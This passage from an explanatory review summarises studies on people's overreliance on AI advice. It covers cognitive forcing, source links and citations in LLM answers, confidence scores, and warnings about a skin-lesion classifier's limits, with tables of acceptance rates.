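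When Miller described the two friends to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. The audience was judging a description, though, and tests with working tools have had more mixed results. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* that Ma et al. compared recommendations with balanced evidence on a text-classification task and found that each had advantages and disadvantages. Zhang et al. gave pilots a tool that showed constraints at nearby airports instead of recommending one. The pilots accepted this tool more readily than recommendations and overrelied on it less, but they decided faster when they had both constraints and recommendations.

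### Asking for the person's own answer first

Another approach keeps the AI's recommendation but makes people think before they use it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. These reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone. They worked best for people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait called "need for cognition".

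But Vasconcelos and colleagues note that cognitive forcing also made people accept less of the right advice, and Miller reports no significant difference in overall performance. This looks like the reverse of the table of a hundred cases, with people catching more errors but ending with the same score. That is an improvement where missed errors do serious harm, though people liked the cognitive forcing versions least.

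People who commit to an answer first can notice when the system disagrees and have an answer to defend, but they still may not know whether its explanation is wrong. Estate agents noticed such disagreement when explanations showed them that the system worked differently from the way they did. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians deferred less to the system when they made a diagnosis before seeing its diagnosis. But in Khanna and colleagues' study, medical students always chose a drug first, and many still gave up the right one after reading GPT-4o's explanation.

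Reicherts and colleagues had 21 people put together investment portfolios for a cautious 40-year-old. One AI assistant recommended funds. The other asked people to write down their plan and their reasons, then commented on what they wrote. People made slightly better portfolios with the assistant that commented, but the one that recommended funds took less effort and gave them more new ideas. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred. Because the study was small and the task had no single right answer, it can't show whether writing down their reasons made people better at spotting bad advice.

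*First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions prompting people to reason about an LLM's answer help them recognise flawed claims. But Palod and colleagues cite a study of several interventions for LLM advice that reduced overreliance without making reliance more appropriate overall. Asking people about a particular weak step may help more than a general instruction to think, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to show that.

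### Sources and contradictions

Sources give people something to check other than the explanation. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered two-option questions with help from an LLM called Theta. The researchers had written Theta's responses in advance with real LLMs and made half of its answers wrong. They varied whether each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

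| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more likely, and people who saw only the answers accepted more wrong ones than right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources improved discrimination by raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

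The benefit was modest. People who saw only sources got about 53% of the questions right, compared with the 50% they would have got by accepting every answer. Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people reached the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't, though those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

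Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in ways readers could have caught without looking anything up. For example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes the share about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. These rates come from different questions, so the contradictions may not have caused the difference. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so we also don't know whether contradictions would have made people less likely to accept right answers.

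Sources can mislead people when they seem to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with CORA, an LLM system that searches medical texts and cites them. Before giving their final answer, the physicians rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA.

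| | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, adopted CORA's right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right at first, resisted CORA's wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These figures don't show that citations caused the physicians to change their minds. The physicians' own ratings determined which column a case fell into, and a physician who was starting to agree with CORA's answer may have rated its citations more generously, despite instructions to rate them separately. Every physician saw citations, so the study also can't show how they would have responded to the answers alone. The 92% and 35% come from only 48 decisions.

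The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions, and the paper's percentages imply that a majority found support for about 85% of CORA's right answers and 46% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.9, so a supportive citation should have raised the odds that CORA was right from 7:1 to 13:1. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, a physician who checked the citation could easily come away reassured.

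The two studies may have reached different results partly because Kim and colleagues took their links from a separate search tool, whereas CORA wrote its answers from the texts it cited. The linked pages mostly contained accurate information, so they often contradicted Theta's wrong answers. If CORA picked an irrelevant guideline, its answer and citation would share the mistake, much as the officer and her system might share a mistaken belief about trainee surgeons.

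### Uncertainty and known limits

A system can also tell people how likely it is to be wrong. Zhang et al., cited by Palod and colleagues, found that confidence scores made people's trust better calibrated but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. Probabilities didn't make people more accurate in the law-school question study either. Li and Steyvers's participants did learn to use confidence scores well, but they found out after every trial whether they had judged correctly.

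People learn even less about a particular case from general warnings. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reports an experiment in which 418 British adults rated their trust in an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Before they started, one group learned that blurring, rotating or brightening a photo could greatly change the system's prediction even though the lesion was the same. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

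The warning had a small and inconsistent effect on ratings of individual cases. It had no clear effect on overall trust once the researchers controlled for differences such as how readily people trusted AI in general. Trust also did not become better calibrated as people worked through the cases.

The particular set of 15 cases that people saw seemed to matter far more, accounting for about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust matched the system's performance, while the introductions added about 3%. The researchers infer that people noticed how well the system was doing, but much of this effect could arise even if nobody did. If everyone gave the system a trust rating of 70 out of 100, they would appear to trust it too much if it got 60% of their cases right and too little if it got 80% right. The set of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust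 ratings themselves. Participants never learned which lesions were melanomas, so they had little chance to discover when to trust the system.
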